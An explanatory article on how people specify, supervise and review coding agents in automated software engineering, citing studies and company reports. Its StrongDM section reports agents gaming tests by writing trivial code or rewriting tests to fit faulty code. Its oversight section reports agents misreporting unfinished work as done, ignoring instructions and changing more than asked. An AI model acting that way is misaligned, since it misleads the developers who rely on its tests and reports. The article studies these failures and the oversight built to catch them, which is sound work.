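# Human roles in automated software engineering

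## How automated software engineering works and where people enter it

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this themselves. In automated software engineering, coding agents write the code and do a growing part of the other work. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a task is done. A person describes the task in ordinary English, and the agent returns a finished change to the program.

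Agents have quickly taken on more of the work of writing code. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, more than 40% of the changes proposed in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figure overstates how much agents do alone, because people may rework the drafts and proposed changes may not be accepted. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) put AI's share of new code at the company at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall, and added that engineers approve that code. Whether their approval is necessary or mostly slows the work down depends on how the rest of the process is organized.

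### One change, from goal to complaint

Suppose an online shop handles refunds by hand: customers send an email, and someone in support looks up the order and returns the money. The head of support wants a refund button on the order page. The pipeline is the whole path from that wish to a working button, and back again when the button malfunctions. Programmers often speak of the software development life cycle, which Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes as the path from planning through coding, testing and release. The pipeline also includes feedback from users after release.

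Automated software engineering starts with a goal that somebody has to choose. A shop, for example, could spend the week on a better search box or on something else. Companies used to be strict about this choice because engineers were expensive. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review vendor CodeRabbit, says in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) that this constraint has gone and anyone can now turn an idea into code. Gill has an interest in saying so, because his company sells tools to review that code. Still, when a draft costs a few dollars, building it can be cheaper than meeting to discuss it.

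The request "add a refund button" is too vague to build from. It leaves open whether a customer can get a refund 31 days after the purchase, whether the money goes back to the card or becomes store credit, and how to refund an order paid for partly with a gift card. A specification is a statement of what the software should do, in prose, examples, tests or logic, and whoever writes it has to answer questions like these. If nobody mentions gift cards, the agent will still write code that handles them in some way, but nobody will have specified how. A person can write the specification or correct one that an agent has drafted.

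The agent then opens the shop's files, finds the code that handles orders and payments, writes new lines and tries them out. It checks whether they work mainly by running tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. One test might create a €40 order, press the button and check that exactly €40 was refunded. Another presses the button twice and checks that the shop refunded the money only once. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. A person can watch and interrupt, or answer if the agent stops to ask a question, but people mostly do something else while it runs.

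An agent's harness is everything that people (or other agents) build to make its work reliable: documents, tools, tests, automatic rules and feedback. The shop's harness might include a page on how the company handles money, a practice copy of the payment system with fake cards, and a rule that rejects any code that displays a card number. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) defines the idea most broadly, as "Agent = Model + Harness", and says the reason to build a harness is that engineers can supervise less when they trust the result. Someone who adds a rule to the harness influences the refund button even if they don't know about it.

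When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a body of code, submitted for checking before anyone accepts it. It shows the old lines next to the new ones, with a short explanation. The shop is still unchanged at this point. To merge is to accept the change into the shared code, and a merge gate is a condition that the change must meet first. Some merge gates are automatic, such as a rule that every test must pass. Another common gate is human review, which requires an engineer to read the change and approve it. The engineer can also reject it or ask for corrections. In machine review, another AI agent or a separate run of the agent that wrote the code does the same task.

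After the merge, the shop releases the new code by copying it to the computers that serve its customers, perhaps starting with one customer in twenty. A person can choose when to release it, and can remove the button if the numbers look odd.

Three days later, a customer complains that the button refunded only €10 of a €40 order. The customer had paid €30 with a gift card and €10 with a bank card. The tests had all passed because they only used orders paid entirely by bank card. Somebody now has to decide what the shop owes and whether the button needs a new rule, and that decision becomes the next goal. The complaint is an example of external feedback, which is information from outside the model and its instructions. Software can also provide such feedback. A bookkeeping program that compared refunds with order totals could have detected the same problem on the first day.

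People can enter the pipeline at almost any point, and in most companies they do so informally, by typing into a chat window. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard process for this. A person starts with a written briefing. An agent that runs into a difficult trade-off sends a consultation request, and at the end it submits a bundle of evidence that the change is ready to merge. The person answers each request and bundle with a recorded decision, so that anyone can later look up who decided what. The paper presents this as a vision for the field to debate, not as a method backed by results. The consultation request is probably the most useful part, since a person who can rely on the agent to ask doesn't have to watch it constantly.

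### In, on and out of the loop

People can choose where to enter the software engineering process. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes two loops. The "why loop" runs from an idea to working software and back to a better idea. The "how loop" beneath it produces the code, tests and designs that the why loop needs, and contains smaller loops, down to writing and testing a few lines of code.

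A person *in the loop* approves each step, typically by reading every line an agent writes. A person *on the loop* builds and adjusts the process the agents follow. A person *out of the loop* says what the software should do and judges only the finished product, which is roughly what programmers mean by "vibe coding".

The difference is clearest when the agent makes a mistake, such as storing prices as decimal fractions so that refunds are off by a cent. An engineer in the loop fixes the line or tells the agent to fix it. An engineer on the loop changes the harness by adding a sentence to the documents saying that amounts are always whole cents, and an automatic rule that rejects anything else. That rule then applies to every later run, including runs on future features. An owner out of the loop learns of the error from an accountant. *Harness Engineering*, by OpenAI's Lopopolo, recommends,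 much as Morris does, turning unwritten quality standards into documents, automatic rules, tests and specialised review agents.

Morris, who works for the software consultancy Thoughtworks, wants people on the loop and argues against both alternatives. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so a person who insists on reading everything becomes the bottleneck. Morris also opposes leaving the how loop entirely to agents, because agents, like people, work faster and get stuck less in well-organised code, and somebody has to keep it well organised. Morris grants that an engineer can often fix in seconds a problem that an agent has repeatedly failed to solve. These arguments are based on experience, not measurements.

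The position may not be stable, either. Morris expects people to start asking agents for improvements to the harness, then have the agents score their own suggestions for risk and benefit, and finally accept those with good scores automatically. Morris suspects that for routine work the result might look a lot like people out of the loop.

Morris always leaves the why loop to people, who will run it "because we're the ones who want what it produces". That is a good reason for people to own the goal but a weaker one for them to spell it out, since a system could learn a lot about refunds from the shop's old emails.

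### Levels of automation

Another common vocabulary comes from the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, who modeled it on the official levels of driving automation. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes its six levels, numbered zero to five.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggestions or snippets from a model |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews all of them |
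| 2 | Junior developer | Works side by side with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Leaves most of the writing to the model and reviews full time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans; agents do the rest |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; reads no code |

*The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* (Phoenix) describes level 4 as writing the specification, leaving for twelve hours, and coming back to see whether the tests pass. Level 5, the dark factory, is named after robot factories that leave the lights off because robots don't need to see. Shapiro describes it as "a black box that turns specs into software" and knew of a handful of teams working this way in January 2026, each with fewer than five people. StrongDM is one company that has described its dark factory in public. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious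 software* (Willison, 2026) reports that a team of three there made it a rule that people neither write nor review code. The team designed the system that builds and tests the software, which in Morris's terms puts them on the loop rather than out of it.

The ladder is one observer's impression. Shapiro says in the opening lines, which another blog post called *The Five Levels* quotes, that it comes from watching dozens of companies move through the same stages. Phoenix objects to the idea that a developer or a model "is" at some level, and instead assigns the level to the body of code, depending on how much of it a machine can verify. The objection seems right, and it means that the same company, with the same staff and agents, could sensibly run its help pages at level 5 and its refunds at level 3.

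Shapiro's scale also measures only one thing, roughly how much code a person still reads. Hassan and colleagues' scale, which also runs from 0 to 5, measures the size of the task a machine can take over. They distinguish agency, the capacity to carry out plans towards a given goal, from autonomy, the capacity to form the goals. At their level 3, a system is given a technical goal ("add a caching layer") and works out the changes to the code. At level 4, it is given a broad mandate in one domain, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and works out the goals itself. Level 5 extends this to any domain. A dark factory that depends on people to write its specifications is at the top of Shapiro's scale but only around level 3 on Hassan and colleagues' scale. "Fully automated" can mean that nobody reads the code or that nobody chooses the goal, and companies have moved much further towards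 the first.

### Three grounds for keeping a person

Why might the pipeline need any of these people? There are three separate grounds, and they fail under different conditions.

One reason to involve people is *information*, since only they know what they want. Someone in support knew the shop's rule about gift cards, and programming skill alone would not have produced it. This reason no longer holds when the knowledge is already recorded where a machine can read it. Ten years of refund emails, for example, probably contain the gist of the gift-card policy. The reason is strongest when people have not yet decided what they want, as when the owner has to see the button work before knowing whether they still like the idea.

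Most people who defend human review have *reliability* in mind, the argument that people catch errors that machines miss. Whether they do is a question of fact, and the answer can change with every new model. Review improves reliability only when it catches errors that would otherwise get through. A reviewer can therefore be useful while finding fewer faults than a machine, as long as some of them are faults the machine missed. Finding many faults adds nothing if the tests would have caught the same ones.

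*Authority* is a ground for involving people because someone must have the right to decide and must answer for the result. Better models don't remove this need. Even if an agent wrote flawless refund code, the shop would still need someone entitled to commit its money and someone whom a customer, a bank or a court can hold to account. But a person can exercise authority rarely. The owner can decide once that refunds under €100 go out automatically and never review one. Authority is also easy to fake. An engineer who approves forty pull requests without reading them has signed off on the changes without judging whether they should be merged.

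A single human step often depends on a person's knowledge, ability to catch errors, and authority all at once, which is one reason arguments about it stay unresolved. The engineer who reviews the refund button may know about gift cards, may notice that a double click pays twice, and takes responsibility for the approval. A company that wants to drop this review has to replace all three. It can write the gift-card rule into the specification and add a test for the double click, but it still has to decide who answers for the change. Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-generated code shows that Google has kept authority with people, but not how many errors those engineers catch.

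### Essential roles and overhead

A human role is essential if removing it makes results worse and no available machine step can fix the problem for an acceptable amount of time and money. Results here include having someone who can answer for the work, because otherwise authority would never count as essential. A human step is overhead if the time and money it takes outweigh the losses it prevents.

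Some invented numbers make the second definition clearer. If reading a change takes €30 of an engineer's time, and one reading in 200 prevents a loss of €2,000, the reading saves an average of €10 per change, which is less than it costs, so it is overhead. If the loss would have been €20,000, the reading saves €100 and is worth paying for. Even then the role need not be essential, since a machine reviewer might catch the same faults for €1. Many human steps fall between overhead and essential because they are worth their cost only until a cheaper alternative appears. A step can also change category when a new model is released or when faults start to cause larger losses, as they might if the shop began selling cars.

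A slow step may be useful work rather than overhead. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raise coding productivity, but that code review keeps the full gain from reaching the firms' output. Reviews take longer and draw more comments. A larger share of changes also needs revision, which may well mean that reviewers are finding real faults. Further measurement is needed to tell whether the delay outweighs the losses that review prevents.

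A role, as distinct from a job, is something a person contributes to the pipeline, and one person may contribute it to many agents at once. If a company goes from twenty engineers to two, and those two still decide what counts as a refund and are accountable for the money, the role has survived the loss of eighteen jobs. Conversely, a department can be large and overworked even though most of its work is overhead.

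## Specification: saying what the software should do

Suppose the head of support settles one open question about the refund button by writing, "Customers can use it for 30 days." An agent builds the button and writes two tests, both of which pass. The first creates an order from ten days ago and checks that the button refunds it. The second creates an order from 90 days ago and checks that the button does not refund it.

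The head of support meant 30 days from the day the parcel arrives. The agent counted from the day of the order, which is equally reasonable. A customer who orders on 1 March, gets the parcel on 8 March and presses the button on 4 April is 34 days past the order but only 27 days past the delivery, so the shop wrongly refuses the refund. Code based on either reading passes both tests, because 10 days is within the limit and 90 days is well beyond it from either date. Extra tests from the same agent probably wouldn't help, because it would count from the order date in those too. It would test that the button stops working 31 days after the order, and its code would pass.

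A specification is complete if its owner would accept every program that satisfies it, and almost none are. Adding "after delivery" to the time limit settles the March customer's case, but if another customer orders two shirts that arrive a week apart, the shop still has to decide which delivery the limit runs from. A specification that settled the program's behaviour in every situation would be about as long and exact as the program itself.

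Most gaps are harmless. The agent can choose its own variable names and copy the look of the button from the rest of the site. But it also guesses at the gaps that matter, as it would have with the gift cards, and a wrong guess about refund dates looks as finished as a right one. Human programmers guess too, but an article published by O'Reilly argues that their slowness used to limit the damage, because a tester or a senior engineer had time to notice the case nobody had described. An agent can build a whole plausible system before anyone has agreed on what the system should do.

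### Prose, examples, tests and logic

People can write the refund rule in several forms, which differ in cost and in how much a machine can check.

| Form | The refund rule in that form | Cost of writing it | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Refunds until 30 days after delivery" | Minutes | Nothing exactly; a model can give an opinion on whether the code matches |
| Example | "Arrived 8 March, requested 4 April: pay" | Minutes per example | That one case, once someone turns it into a test |
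| Acceptance test | A program that creates this order, presses the button and checks the payment | Hours, mostly for the practice payment system | The chosen cases, again after every change |
| Formal logic | For every order: paid → request date − delivery date ≤ 30 | Once years for a large program, now much less | Every possible case, under stated assumptions |

Examples probably give the most benefit for the effort. The one in the table settles whether the order date or the delivery date counts, even if the person who wrote it never noticed the question. An acceptance test, which checks a feature the way a user would encounter it, takes more work because somebody has to build fake orders and a fake bank for it. Running it afterward takes almost no effort, but it still covers only the cases that somebody chose.

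Logic covers all of them, and that makes mistakes in it easy to miss. The formula in the table means that if the button pays, the request came in time, so a button that never pays anyone satisfies it. The shop also needs the reverse rule, that the button pays whenever the request comes in time. Even together, the two rules don't specify the amount. Some wishes can't be expressed in a given notation. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes this point about TLA+, a popular language for describing the design of systems in which many things happen at once. Wayne teaches and promotes the language, but warns that people can verify a property only after they have thought of it.

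Specifying software in formal logic and proving that the code meets the specification used to take too much work for nearly everyone. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand to verify it. The group estimates that the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, and thinks it could do it again in under ten.

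### How much to write down

Someone who gives an agent one vague sentence then has to read the result, explain what they meant and try again. Specifying everything in advance can take as much work as writing the program. The O'Reilly article places the lowest total effort somewhere in between, at a level of detail that depends on the work. Routine work, such as moving data from one format to another, benefits from a lot of detail because its rules are easy to state and test. For exploratory work, the article recommends setting boundaries and leaving the outcome open. Chains of agents need the most detail because each agent treats the previous one's misunderstanding as fact. These recommendations come from experience, and the article offers no measurements to support them.

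The same trade-off applies to each detail. Suppose writing down the delivery-date rule takes €5 of somebody's time. Without the rule, the agent would guess wrong one time in ten, and a wrong guess costs €200 in repairs and angry customers. Writing it down then saves €20 on average, four times its cost. By contrast, the agent may well pick the wrong button colour, but the head of support will see it immediately and a new version costs very little. So it makes sense to write down the details where a mistake might only come to light through a complaint a month later, and to leave out those where people will notice it as soon as they try the product.

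Too much text can also make the agent perform worse. Language models become less reliable as their input grows, and old plans tend to stay in the files after the code has changed. If one document starts the refund period at the order date and a newer one starts it at delivery, an agent may try to follow both. The O'Reilly article therefore recommends deleting most of a design document once code and tests cover the same content, and keeping what code expresses badly, such as the business reasons for a rule.

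### The StrongDM software factory

StrongDM, the company with the dark factory, has made specification almost the entire human job. Its AI team was building security software that manages users' permissions across connected services, a kind of software one would expect people to review before shipping. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, recounts starting the team with colleagues Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025. McCarthy had noticed in late 2024 that agents using a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 could work on long tasks without piling up errors until the program collapsed. In their first hour, the three wrote a charter whose most important line, in McCarthy's view, was "Hands off". The team bans people from both writing and reviewing code. The ban on reviewing is more radical, since other teams, including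 one at OpenAI, have also given up writing code by hand.

At first they made little progress. They added tests, and the agents began to cheat. If a test checks only that a function returns "yes" for one permitted user, a function that always returns "yes" will pass. The tests were also in the same codebase as the program, so an agent could rewrite a test to match faulty code.

The team then turned to what it calls "scenarios", which are end-to-end stories about a user, such as a new employee who joins the finance department and needs access to certain files. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them and so can't fit their code to them. Researchers who train models similarly hold back part of their data for the final test.

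A language model judges the results. McCarthy calls the measure "satisfaction" and defines it as the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. If the team ran 50 scenarios 20 times each and the judge approved 970 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. A percentage makes sense because much of the team's software contains language models, so its behavior varies between runs. It can also mislead, because the 30 failures might be scattered glitches or might include every run in which a dismissed employee tries to log in.

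To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team needed services that wouldn't block it or charge for each request, so it had agents build imitations of six outside services, including the login service Okta, the workplace chat Slack and Google Docs. Willison says the method was roughly to give an agent a service's public documentation and have it write a program that behaves the same way. Taylor added a useful check, which was that widely used libraries for connecting to the real service should also work with the imitation. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the imitations let the team test failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on the live services.

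All this uses a lot of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens. Willison calculates that this is roughly $20,000 per engineer per month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price, because a company would need very profitable products to pay for it.

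The factory produced working software. Willison visited in October 2025, when the team was three months old, and saw the agents, the imitation services and many simulated users running through scenarios. The team has since released a data store with about 32,000 lines of code. It also released the specification of its coding agent, Attractor, as three text files with no code, and advised readers to have their own agents build it. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for "intent specification and systems-level correction".

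The quality of the software is unknown. McCarthy gives no defect rate, satisfaction score or comparison with a team that reads its code. Nothing public since February 2026 seems to provide this information or show whether the factory still works this way. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible if an intruder got in through code that nobody had read.

Held-out scenarios make cheating hard, but even in theory they don't fill gaps in what people asked for. If nobody writes a scenario about a parcel that takes a week to arrive, the button that counts from the order date can still score 100%. Held-out scenarios probably also become less effective with use, because an agent told that it failed a scenario learns something about what the scenario contains.

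### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof covers the cases nobody thought to write a scenario for. Models are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software, and would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

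Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crashes it. The two companies turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical claims that no input under 64 megabytes would make the program crash, misuse its memory or fail one of its internal checks. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs.

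Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. No person could read them all, but no one needs to because the proof checker has checked them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

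The proofs cover only the stated claims and don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, on one kind of chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of the Linux operating system. Anthropic and Theorem also had an unusually easy specification to write. Practically everyone wants a program not to crash, so nobody had to ask the libraries' users what they wanted. But a program that provably never crashes can still fail to do its job, such as a refund button that pays nobody. For the compression code in Linux, Claude went further and proved that the code follows the published standard for its data format, a specification that people had also written long before.

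Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, name two questions that a proof checker cannot settle. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have reason to praise it and to insist that it needs experts, but their examples are convincing. One question is whether the mathematical description matches the real program. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used data store, in the language that Wayne teaches. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of the method Etcd is based on, which passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem by making their claims about the compiled programs, the instructions the chip runs, but the layers that a proof does not cover can still fail. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes fuzzing a verified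 compression program and finding a memory error in the software that ran it.

Their other question is whether the theorem expresses what people want. In one test, researchers asked a model to translate a deliberately false step into logic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

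A large share of "verified" code may have been checked for very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt another team's system, in which a model solves short programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one standard set of tasks. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result, and 94.7% of the accepted programs had none. For those, the checker had confirmed things like whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a clause that referred to a separate specification. The 1.9% figure is a little harsh, since a clause can be meaningful without such a reference, and the prompt's examples contained no "ensures" clauses to imitate.

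The team also built its own system, which rejects any proof that isn't tied to a specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests, presumably because the model had usually written a specification that was too weak or wrong. Vempaty and colleagues give an invented example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 then has a valid proof.

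### Whether models can write the specification

If proofs and code both take little effort to produce, the specification is the obvious next thing to automate, and agents can already infer one from existing code. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, decide what should be true of it and try to prove it, with almost no human work. On three real projects, they proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This works when the code mostly does what its owners want, because a contradiction then points to a mistake. It works less well when the code consistently follows a wrong rule. An agent that studied the shop's finished button could conclude that refunds are supposed to run from the order date.

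Models also make ordinary mistakes in specifications. *VERINA* (2025), a set of test problems for verified code, includes a case in which a model wrote "less than" where it needed "at most", which excluded valid inputs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote formally valid statements 89.5% of the time but faithful ones only 60.5% of the time. They also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written specifications. Having a second agent look for flaws in the first one's draft, as the O'Reilly article suggests, should catch contradictions and forgotten cases, but it can't reveal that the head of support was thinking of the delivery date.

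For that the agent has to ask. The most realistic test of this is Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, which adapts 100 real jobs from the freelance website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to whoever did it. An agent gets the client's incomplete request, asks as many questions as it likes, and then has to build the software without further help. Two of the weaker models tried the same jobs under three conditions:

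| Jobs completed | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the jobs after asking questions. The 5% and 6% figures probably understate how well guessing works, because an agent that doesn't ask may also not know the input and output format the tests expect, and will then fail even if it understood the business perfectly. When the researchers quizzed the agents that had asked questions, the agents still gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

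Asking users more questions doesn't always help a coding agent more. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then looked at which questions users could answer. Users can usually report what they saw, such as the address in an error message, but not the program's internal state. The researchers trained a small model to ask only useful, answerable questions. Its questions helped a coding agent as much as those of GPT-5, a far larger model, even though it asked three per task and GPT-5 asked five. The missing detail that seemed to matter most was the error itself, which an agent can often find by running the program instead of asking the user.

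Asking for clarification is easier in these experiments than in practice. SWE-Clar tells its agents to clarify important details, and *ClarEval* (2026), which takes clear programming tasks and deliberately makes them vague, tells agents to ask whenever something is ambiguous. The agent that built the refund button had no such instruction and saw nothing ambiguous.

The simulated clients are also unrealistically good at answering questions. In SWE-Clar, another model plays the client with the complete requirements, and a supervisor checks each reply. Real clients reveal their wishes gradually. In the Upwork conversations behind the benchmark, about 30% of the requirements missing from the first request came up only after the first quarter of the exchange. Clients may have known some of these all along, in which case a better interviewer could have got them sooner, but they may have worked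 out others only after seeing a draft. The head of support can say right away that the 30 days start at delivery, but may never have thought about two shirts arriving in two parcels. An agent that asks about the parcels is asking for a decision, and it may do better to propose a rule and let the head of support object.

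## Correcting agents during the work

Once the head of support has decided when the 30 days start, the agent begins to build the refund button. The engineer in charge can watch and stop the agent if it starts rewriting the tax calculation, let it work unsupervised and find out afterwards what it changed, or block its access to the tax files beforehand.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they keep agents under control. The researchers sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work: control set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards.

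### Four forms of oversight work

Developers start to control an agent before it has a task. They write standing instructions about the codebase, list things the agent may never do, such as deleting certain files, and decide how much it can do without asking. Some of the 17 developers put a lot of time into this, and others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent anyway. One was using an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on.

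In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer who could not get a plan right wrote the central few lines of code and left the rest to the agent. The hard part is knowing how much detail to specify. One developer complained that an agent asked for a trip from X to Y with a break at T will build exactly that route, whereas a programmer would add a setting for the length of the break. People seem to read plans critically. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

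The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the rest skimmed it. They noticed trouble from crude signs, such as an unusually long run. Attempts to redirect an agent that had gone wrong often failed, so some developers found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too small to be worth monitoring.

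Reviewing the agent's code after it was written got the most discussion. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect them to answer questions about the code in meetings. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found code they hadn't written harder to understand. After every correction, they felt they had to reread all the code in case the agent had changed something else.

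So the developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done and skimmed its summaries for anything odd. They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were good enough and people took full responsibility for them.

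That condition matters because the shortcuts tend to fail together. An agent that misunderstands the refund period will probably repeat the mistake in its plan, its tests and its summary. The plan is probably the best of the three to check, since it gives the period in one line that the head of support can read, such as "30 days from the order date".

Seventeen interviews can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets for using agents. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects the questions. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

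### How often people step in

Watching may have become more common since then. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%).

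Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained 2%. The rest is unexplained, and some of it may come from individual developers adjusting to the task. Still, supervision seems to depend a good deal on personal habit. If so, some developers are watching agents too much or others too little.

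Logs are better evidence of what people do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) uses records from the software vendor Jellyfish. In the table, a run is the time an agent works from a human message until it next stops.

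| Source | Data up to | Median run | Longest 0.1% of runs exceed | How often people interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 45 seconds | 45 minutes | 5% of runs for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
| jellyfishresearch | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes | Not known |
| Baumann and colleagues | September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes | 4.5% of runs |

Most runs end before anyone would think of interrupting, so people usually correct the agent in their next message. Baumann and colleagues found that users push back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something failed. People tend to leave long runs alone. In 83% of jellyfishresearch's longest runs, a person was active for at most 30% of the time. A long run doesn't always involve much work, though. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for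 an automatic build to finish.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That seems right, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

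Sources disagree about how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In the SWE-chat sessions, the agent asked in only about 3% of runs, less often than people interrupted it. If the SWE-chat figure is typical, people have to notice most misunderstandings themselves.

Knowing the subject helps people correct agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 sessions with Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in a verified success 15% of the time if the user seemed to be an expert in the task, and 4% of the time if the user seemed to be a novice. The comparison is a bit circular, because the model judged both expertise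 and success from the same transcripts and counted correcting Claude as a sign of expertise.

### What people correct

When developers correct agents, they are often repeating themselves. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for pushback in 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns. The agent had violated an explicit instruction in 38% of them, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% (for instance, by calling an unfinished feature done), and written faulty code in 18%. Some breakdowns belong to more than one group.

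About 90% of the breakdowns led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Tang and colleagues could see how the problem ended in only 9% of the breakdowns. In those cases, the agent fixed the problem after pushback 91% of the time and corrected itself without prompting 3% of the time. These figures overstate how much agents depend on people, because the researchers found breakdowns by searching for pushback and would rarely have found a mistake that an agent quietly repaired.

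A session was also more likely to have a breakdown if the previous session on the same codebase had one (52%, compared with 34% otherwise). Breakdowns became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but ignored instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them.

A machine can repeat a developer's instructions to an agent, since this requires no new information. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that runs beside a coding agent, detects when it has strayed from its instructions or run into certain other problems, and sends it a correction. Its developers tested it at a company where thousands of programmers use the agent. The agent recovered in 90% of the conversations that needed one correction, and engineers had to intervene less often. Better models also need less correction. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users, the best-performing agents needed the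 fewest corrections. Correcting an agent that has misread the developer's intention is harder to automate, because somebody has to know what the developer intended.

### OpenAI's experiment without hand-written code

A team at OpenAI tried to make each correction only once. It started in late August 2025 with an empty codebase and a rule that no person would write code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, tests, documentation, internal tools and the first version of its own instructions. Lopopolo reports that by February 2026 the codebase had about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers did most of this before the team grew to seven, and output per engineer rose as it grew. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used an internal test version of the application, which Lopopolo doesn't name. The team estimates that writing the code by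 hand would have taken ten times as long.

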